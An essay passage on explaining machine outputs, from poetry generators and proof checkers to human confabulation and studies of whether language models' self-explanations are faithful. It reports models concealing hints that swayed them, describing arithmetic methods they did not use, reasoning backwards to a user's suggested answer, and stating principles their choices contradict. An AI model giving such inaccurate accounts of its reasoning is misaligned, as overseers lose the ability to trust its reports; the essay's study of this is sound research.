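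The word "read" is harder to justify. The program read the article in the sense that a barcode scanner reads barcodes. But saying that someone read a news story suggests that they understood what happened. One article reported that Thai police were looking for a bomb suspect they described as a white Middle-Eastern man. The program's poem has "a white middle-eastern man, like a snowball". The program had matched the words without regard to what they described, as it had with the eye sockets in the Rochdale poem.

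The phrase about flourishes, from the commentary on the same story, is the most misleading of the six. Neither of the rules that use the article can select flourishes, so the program must have chosen this measure at random, as it did for the Rochdale poem. The word "But" suggests that the program weighed the seriousness of the story against a taste for ornament, though none of its steps did so.

An explanation of the steps would have told readers that a random draw selected rare words as the measure, so the bomb plot had no influence on the choice. But it would not have served the designers' purpose of giving readers a context that added to their appreciation of the poem.

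### What a trace is good for

Anyone with access to the program's records can check a trace line by line and replay it. Colton and colleagues, for example, used stored articles to run their program as if it were each day from 1 January to 10 February 2012. Nobody can return a human poet to the same conditions to see whether she writes the same poem.

A replay will differ from the original run unless the records include the results of any random draws. Charnley and colleagues also pointed out that a program may use a source that keeps changing, such as a live news feed, which may be impossible to recreate afterwards.

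The greatest advantage is that people can change an input or a weight and run the program again. If the missing person in the flood story had been "found", with a score of 1, the average would have been −0.6 and the program would have printed "bright". If the designer had weighted mood at 0.3 and sound at 0.7, "bright" would have won by 0.62 to 0.55 even on the day of the flood. A poet can only guess what she would have written in other circumstances. Philosophers treat the ability to answer "what if?" questions as one sign of understanding, but here a person can get the answers by rerunning the program, without understanding anything.

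### Choosing what to leave out

These advantages depend on a trace that people can read, and a large neural network doesn't provide one. A language model with 70 billion numerical settings does roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. Reading these operations at one per second would take more than 4,000 years. Wyse (2019) wrote in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* that we know exactly what happens at individual connections but lack the tools to turn this into explanations that people can understand. Even for small programs, Charnley and colleagues warned that extensive detail may be dull.

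So someone has to summarise the trace, and the trace doesn't determine what belongs in the summary. Any one of three changes would have made the verse program print "bright" on the day of the flood: a milder news item, a threshold of −1.5 instead of −1, or a dictionary that scored "flood" at −1. The bad news, the high threshold and the low score for "flood" are therefore all accurate explanations of what it printed. A reader of the poem would want the first, and a programmer who thought the program was too gloomy would want one of the others.

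People choose which steps to include in an explanation according to what matters to them. This is a good objection to the idea that an explanation can consist of steps and nothing else. It is a weaker objection to leaving out the machine's reasons, because the interests that guide the choice belong to the people who ask and answer the question. Explaining an output to a programmer by citing a threshold, for example, doesn't imply that the program wanted anything.

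One way to choose what to cite is to use the measures by which the program judged its own work. *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (2019) takes this approach with a program that writes Finnish poems. The text accompanying a poem should explain it by the measures the program applied, such as rhyme, metre and sentiment. Such an explanation leaves out most of the computation, but the measures it cites did affect the result.

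An explanation chosen only because people find it easy to follow can lose its connection to the process that produced the output. In *Explaining Creative Artifacts*, Varshney, Rajani and Socher (2020) start from a finished product and work out a chain of associations by which a person might have arrived at it. One of their examples is a new spice mixture of thyme, clove, tangerine peel oil, French lavender and lavender flower. Their method places ingredients closer together on a map the more flavour compounds they share, then finds the shortest route that visits them all. One step on the route links lavender flower to clove because they share methyl benzoate, carvone and linalyl acetate.

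That may be a good reason to combine them, and a cook could check it. But Varshney and colleagues say the chain need not match the algorithm that produced the mixture, whose inner workings they consider irrelevant to their purpose. Because their explanation mentions no wishes or feelings and is as dry as a trace, a reader could easily mistake it for an account of what the system did.

### Levels of description

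The trace of the verse program listed averages and totals but left out the voltages in the computer's circuits, although a complete record of the voltages would also have been a full account of how the program arrived at "grey". The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of such choices of description in *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information.

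His example was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that suits its task. A cash register adds, which suits shopping because the order in which a customer presents her goods shouldn't change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors that perform the procedure.

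The computational level covers why a machine performs a computation, without attributing wishes to the machine. The register adds because of how prices work, and it needn't care about the bill. Similarly, the fact that dark words suit a poem about a flood explains why the verse program's rule is sensible, whether or not the program can feel sad. Someone who stops attributing reasons to a machine can therefore still explain what its computation is for.

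People can read the verse program's algorithmic level because its designer wrote it. A neural network gets its procedure from training, and researchers have to discover it afterwards. Wyse describes an early success by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, who trained a network on Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. They gave the network no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet a simple classifier could distinguish positive from negative reviews using the network's internal activity, and its classification depended on a single unit. When the researchers held this unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated new reviews, the reviews were correspondingly favourable or unfavourable.

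"The review was hostile because the sentiment unit had a negative value" explains the output by a step that produced it, in terms a person can understand. Experiments support this explanation, and it is much more informative than a list of multiplications. But the unit's value, like the verse program's mood, is not evidence that the network disliked the product.

Circuit tracing extends this approach to whole chains of steps in language models. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute network to imitate parts of the model, then graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others leading to an output. In one test, they gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write the next. Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the new line,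 which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also traced how the model adds two numbers.

An explanation built from such features refers to a rhyme, a candidate word and the effect of that word on the rest of the line. This is more abstract than a description of the arithmetic, but it doesn't give the model's reasons. Lindsey and colleagues called the behavior planning, and the model did switch to another rhyme when the first was blocked, as one would expect of something with a goal. That still doesn't show that the model liked the sound of "rabbit". The method also involves a good deal of selection, since people group and label the features, and the researchers got satisfying results from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

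### Proofs that nobody can explain

Mathematics should be the best case for explaining by steps alone, because the steps of a proof establish its conclusion with certainty. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It uses only the form of the steps, much as the man in Searle's Chinese room goes only by the shapes of Chinese symbols.

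Many mathematicians think that some correct proofs show why a theorem is true while others show only that it is true. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A proof by induction starts with n = 1, where the formula correctly gives 1. It then shows that if the formula holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1, because adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. This proves the formula for every n, but a reader may have no idea where the formula came from.

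Another proof writes the numbers from 1 to n in a row and then, underneath, from n down to 1. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that. Most readers now see why the formula takes this form. Lean would accept both proofs, and its verdict would not reflect any difference in how much people learn from them, even if that difference lies in the readers and a better mathematician would find both proofs equally clear.

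Checking a proof by its form also does not show what the theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well formed, and only a person who knows what Fermat meant will see that it is the wrong statement.

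OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Xena also cites a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all, and thought the best evidence that they are right was that the proof works.

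In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm every step the next day. Alpöge published no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. He said such a paper would run to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

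The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives every step from the axioms of mathematics to the hypothesis, but people still want to know why it is true. They also lack an account of how Claude and Alpöge found the argument, because a proof doesn't record how it was discovered. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), written before the Riemann proof, notes that human authors can help others absorb a result by describing their insights and false starts, while current AI tools are opaque about how they solve problems.

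De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs partly because they contain ideas that people can grasp and share. In principle, someone who follows an intelligible proof can check it herself instead of taking anyone's word for the theorem, but if the proof is 17 million lines long, she has to trust the checkers.

"Empty" is too strong, however, because mathematicians had already proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without the assumption. The proof may also contain the missing ideas, though nobody has extracted them yet. Alpöge himself expects most of its lines to turn out to be unnecessary. Tao describes a slow process in which mathematicians restate a result, connect it to others and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". That process has to start from a correct proof,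 which the Lean code supplies.

Tao also observes that a proof can be too smooth. When a human author struggles with part of an argument, the text often contains signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Polished AI writing can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. A formal proof is an extreme case, because every step counts equally towards its correctness and nothing marks the few that contain the key idea.

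The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now ask for more than correct steps. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. The public list for the 2027 conference has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Authors must send a video with each paper, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specifies a 20- to 30-minute talk by an author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides, but a person has to present the key ideas, the intuition behind the proofs and the main difficulties.

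The video can't help establish that the theorem is true, because the paper must contain every proof and the speaker may not add or repair one. Yet reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule therefore makes an author's understanding of a proof a requirement in its own right, separate from the proof's correctness. The video is a limited test of that understanding, because reviewers don't have to watch it and can't ask questions during a recording. An author could rehearse an explanation, as the pupil in the earlier example recited Euclid.

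### Chess endgames

Most chess programs choose moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions they reach. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes this combination of a search function and an evaluation function, which goes back to the early 1950s. Deep Blue still used it when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A trace of such a program ends in a score, and someone can always ask why the position deserved that score.

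A chess endgame table leaves no such question open. To build one, programmers list every possible position with a few pieces and mark those that are checkmate. They then work backwards, marking a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for her opponent, and as lost if every move gives her opponent a won position. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. The finished table gives the result of every position and the number of moves to checkmate. Such tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces.

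The table is perfectly reliable for contrastive questions, which ask why one move is better than another. If a player asks why she should move her king forwards rather than sideways, the table may show that moving forwards wins in twelve moves and moving sideways only draws. She can check any other move just as reliably. But if she asks what is wrong with the sideways move, the table can only show her more moves.

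People can explain some endings better than the table does. Suppose a lone king is chasing a pawn toward the far end of the board, and no other piece can help or interfere. Players imagine a square with one side running from the pawn to where it will become a queen. If the king can step into this square on its next move, it will catch the pawn. The rule works because both pieces advance one row or column at a time, so the result depends only on which has further to go. It replaces a great many entries in the table and shows why they are correct.

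Other endings have resisted any such treatment. Some wins in the seven-piece tables take more than 500 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would play earlier discoveries, which took over 200 moves, no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. Players may yet find principles that explain these wins. But there may be none, and each winning move may work only because of how hundreds of later moves turn out. In that case, the list of steps would be the whole explanation, and a program that gave a neat reason for its move would be making it up.

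## Whether self-explanations match what happened inside

People make up neat reasons too, and they usually believe them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when the interviewers asked about it directly.

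The shoppers were confabulating, meaning they sincerely gave reasons that played no part in their choice. The other three pairs had every quality they admired in the pair on the right. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people look at goods from left to right and hold off on choosing the first ones they see. That may not hold generally, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many experiments in which people preferred the middle. But whatever the reason for the effect, the case for confabulation requires only that position swayed the shoppers and that they denied it.

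In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some may have been partly right, as Nisbett and Wilson conceded. A mother's habits could explain why a student said "Tide" rather than another brand, but not why more students said it after learning the pairs.

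Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would have influenced them. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' own mistaken reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by applying a general theory about what usually influences such choices, not by remembering how they made it. An observer can apply the same theory.

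### Defending a face one has rejected

The stocking experiment shows the influence of position only across a group, because any one shopper might have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals' explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They asked for reasons after six of the choices. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected.

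Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including the switches they mentioned afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. In a later version with jams and teas, people noticed no more than a third of the switches, and at most half when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

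Many participants therefore explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Some cited features that only that face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional.

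Confabulated reports resembled true ones in this result, so a listener can't tell them apart by how convincing they sound. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and someone has to argue for the truth of any report. That goes too far, because a true report can resemble a confabulated one and still be true.

These people all understood what stockings and faces were and what the question meant, and their reasons would have been good if true. So even a language model that understood everything it wrote could be wrong about why it wrote it.

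### What people do know about their choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found people much more accurate. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

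The study also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to estimate the weights behind them, with a bonus for accuracy. For homes, the participants' own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. The participants probably had some source of knowledge besides general theories and the record of their own choices.

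The two sets of results are compatible if people know more about their reasons than about the other causes of what they do. Someone who wants a good kitchen counts it in a home's favour, but nobody counted being on the right in favour of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues also made accurate reporting easier by telling participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose and giving them a list of attributes to rate. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, though the correlations remained high when those participants were excluded.

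### Adding one way and describing another

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features represents roughly how big the numbers are and leads to a total near 92. Another group represents that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to a total ending in 5. Together they give 95, since no other number ending in 5 is as close to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

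The researchers also found the features for 6 + 9 active in a reference to an article from volume 36 of a journal. To predict the year of publication, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with a feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the features help to produce the answer.

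The model's reply correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, and a pupil could learn from it, but it is wrong about how the model got the answer. The difference probably comes from training. Whenever a model predicts a wrong digit, training adjusts its settings, and any settings that produce the right digit will do. The model learns to explain sums from texts by people who describe the school method. Nothing in training compares that explanation with how the model adds. The model's account of its own arithmetic is much like a shopper's account of the stockings, because both apply a general theory of how such things happen.

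The school method might be a true explanation if the model wrote out its working before it answered. Each digit it wrote would become part of the text from which it predicted the next, so the carried 1 could help to produce the result. Lindsey and colleagues found that the written reasoning matched the computation in one case, where the model found the square root of 0.64 by taking the square root of 64. In another case, the user suggested an answer for the cosine of a large number, which the model could not calculate. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that would lead to it.

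### Faithful and plausible explanations

A reader could easily accept both the school method and the steps written to reach the user's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish such plausible explanations from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning that produced the model's output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They think the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

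An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

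Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves something out. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of input.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can rarely trace a model's computation in the detail that the addition case required, so they usually test faithfulness by changing the input and observing the effect. In a hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

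In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether two models that write out their reasoning before answering would acknowledge hints that had influenced them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

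Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these answers. The rate also varied with the kind of hint: it was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers found an even larger difference with DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

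A keyword search suggested that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The exact rates are also uncertain. When Young used three automated methods to judge the same cases, their overall figures differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

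### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests can assess a model's explanations only if the model falls for the hints, and that newer models increasingly don't. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the decision and has to guess what the first model would decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Suppose that it guesses right in 80 of 100 cases without the explanations and in 86 with them. The explanations have corrected 6 of the 20 wrong guesses, so the normalised gain is

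(0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, or 30%.

If the predictor had started with 50 right, the same improvement of six cases would be a gain of only 12%, because there would have been 50 wrong guesses to correct. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made the predictions less accurate overall.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

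About 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it avoided intervening when the same number of people would die either way. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve. The men died both times, so the victims' sex predicts its choices better than the principle it stated.

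An explanation that leads to good predictions doesn't necessarily name the right cause. Zerilli's example of the risk tool showed that an explanation citing race might predict the scores of a tool that uses only age and criminal history. Any sensible explanation might also help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

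| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders can't get from their answers. If so, that knowledge adds little, because an outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what makes these explanations useful is therefore available to any capable model that sees the case and the answer.

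### Reports that change with the wording

These explanations cite facts about a patient or a victim, but models also describe their own condition, for example by saying that they are stuck or frustrated. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested such reports by having four models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

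The models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared their accumulated strain and reset them to a neutral state, but only returned a message saying the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. Grok 4, for instance, went from "persistent" and a rating of 5 to "calm determination" and a rating of 3. None of the 200 runs in the study succeeded at the task.

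A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect on every model, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The description of the reset tool mattered most. When Szeider kept it but replaced the soothing message with a neutral one, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction to ignore such language and rate only progress on the task.

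The task stayed the same throughout, but the text given to the model changed, which changes what happens inside the network. The ratings could therefore be accurate reports of an internal state that changed with the wording, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill may be right that she feels less pain, even though the pill has done nothing for her knee. Szeider allows for this and claims only that the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going, whether they are false or accurate. Deciding which they are would require evidence about the internal state itself.

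### Doubts about the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' self-explanations. Many tests remove the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. But a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, and even removing a comma can change its answer. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the removed words mattered in the way the explanation claimed.

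An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Models may still judge whether a review is favourable after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion, apparently by relying on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as evidence against the explanation, since it cited words the model didn't need. They add that asking for an explanation can itself alter the decision.

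These objections are strongest against tests that produce unnatural text. Mayne and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking both cases in most pairs from real data. They also estimated how much randomness had lowered their results. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall in both models must have another cause.

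Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge self-explanations mainly by whether they help people make decisions. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's explanation of a diagnosis as an argument and check it against the patient's symptoms. This is sensible when the explanation is about something in the world, because the argument may be good even if it didn't influence the model. It helps much less when someone needs to know what did influence the model, such as an auditor who suspects that it rejects applicants because of their age. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the auditor still needs some test of faithfulness.

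### Whether models can detect their own states

One of the paper's reasons for doubt is Sarkar's claim that a model has no access to the process behind its answer. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as access. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed that a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state causes the description. For example, a setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If a model running at a high temperature writes a wild sentence, reads it back and concludes that its temperature is high, the temperature has helped to cause a correct report.

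Song and colleagues replied that anyone else who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion. They require privileged access, meaning that a model must have a more reliable way of learning about its state than an outsider has. The experiments on word pairs, homes and films included outside observers for the same reason.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports mixed results by this stricter standard. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it drew on something the records didn't contain. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better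 than other models' answers did.

More direct evidence comes from concept injection, a method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. It mentioned the injected thought before the concept had affected its text, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

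An injected pattern might simply make a model more likely to mention the concept. The grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) account for this. If the injected concept is bread, for example, a response doesn't pass if it denies any injected thought and describes bread as just part of the model's usual thoughts.

Lindsey set four conditions for an introspective report, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also adopts. The report must be accurate, it must change when the internal state changes, and the model must not infer it from text it has already produced. It must also come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The news poet of 2012 would fail this last condition, because its templates turned a low score straight into a remark about bad news.

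Critics suspect that models detect only that something is wrong. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that models can't reliably tell interference with their internal states from manipulation of their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that noticing an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. It asked a model to report which position, if any, researchers had altered. It found that one set of components influenced whether the model reported an alteration and another influenced which position it named.

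*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that models can confuse an injected concept with something they see. Shown only a plain grey picture, a model that handles images correctly reported an injected concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials. Such reports were much rarer when it was shown a real photograph. The researchers then replaced the photograph with grey partway through the network's layers of processing. When they did this at layer 5 or layer 15, correct reports recovered to about 33%. When they did it at layer 25 or later, correct reports fell below 3%, and the model claimed to see the injected concept in 69% to 77% of trials. Information already taken from the photograph apparently led the model to treat the concept as part of the scene.

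In those trials, something inside the model did affect its report, but the report was wrong about where it came from. The people who were handed the wrong photograph made a similar mistake when they cited its features as reasons for their choice. Even a correct report of an injected concept falls far short of a self-explanation. To explain why it wrote "grey" in a poem, a model would have to identify a state that arose naturally during writing and know that this state led to the word.

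### Training models to name what influenced them

Models may learn to explain themselves from texts about people, but researchers could instead train them on evidence about their own decisions. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the word "secretly", because adding it changed the answer.

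The training rewarded a model for mentioning an added word or phrase if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it. A model scores 1 if it mentions every addition that changed its answers and no others, and 0 if it mentions every addition. Both models started near 0. After training, scores reached 0.664 on familiar kinds of question and 0.691 on kinds left out of the training. The researchers also checked that the models weren't earning rewards by copying out the question or keeping their explanations short.

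The researchers had first tried an easier kind of training, teaching the models to say yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose above 0.66, but the models still didn't mention the influential words when explaining their decisions.

The new skill was also fairly narrow. After training on random words, Llama became slightly better at reporting that a user's opinion had influenced it, but Qwen did not. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model with random words. A general ability to inspect their own decisions should have carried over better.

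The models may instead have learned which additions tend to change answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could guess which influences people would report. One could test this by training a second model on the same record of the first model's decisions. If the second model predicted the influential words just as well, the first model's explanations would be accurate but would not be evidence of introspection. They would still be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether age affected a decision, provided they were also accurate about influences the training had not covered.

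## What it takes to have an aesthetic

To have an aesthetic is to have standards of what is good in a work that actually guide one's choices and judgements. A poet who says that the plainer line is better claims to have such standards. A model trained to report its influences might faithfully explain that it preferred one line of verse because that line came first in the prompt, but that wouldn't be an aesthetic reason.

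Other abilities can look like an aesthetic from outside. A camera filter that turns every photograph brown produces a consistent style, but it makes the same change to a masterpiece and a careless snapshot. An analyst at a record company may predict which songs teenagers will like while disliking them all. A child who always takes the green cup has a preference, but he may not see green cups as better. By contrast, a stage designer who moves a chair because the left of the set looks heavy, then looks again and moves it back, is judging for a reason.

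The sentence "I used grey because the picture needed restraint" describes something like the designer's judgement. But a program could print it even if it had only a house style, a prediction of what viewers will like, or a fixed preference for grey.

### Why no list of features makes a vase delicate

*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) divided remarks about art into two kinds. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can make the first kind, such as that a painting uses pale blues or has kneeling figures in the foreground. The second kind, such as that the painting is serene, balanced or graceful, requires taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice such qualities, not personal liking. He accepted that these qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase, for example, may be delicate because of its colours and curves. But he argued that no list of ordinary features can guarantee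 that a word like "delicate" applies.

He compared such words with "intelligent". Solving chess problems and mastering facts always count towards intelligence, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. But someone who hears that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled can still wonder whether it is delicate, because insipid vases have the same features. The colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Ordinary features can only rule a word out. For example, a picture of a few pale grey and blue bars can't be garish.

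Sibley imagined a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from what other people say. He often gives the right verdict, but a slight change in the object can make his rules fail. He also would not notice if someone told him that a clumsy vase was delicate and invented an explanation. In Sibley's view, he guesses that things are delicate but does not see that they are.

A program that adds up points for pale colours and curved lines is in this man's position. A neural network may not be, since it learns from examples, as Sibley thought people do, and need not use any rule that a person could state. A digital picture is a complete list of ordinary features, the colours of all its points. If grace depends on such features, some calculation could in principle separate graceful pictures from the rest. But reading that calculation could not convince anyone that a picture is graceful.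 Sibley's argument therefore limits what a step explanation can do more than what a machine can detect. "Curvature 0.7, saturation 0.2" might be the true explanation of why a program printed "graceful" and still give a reader no grounds to agree.

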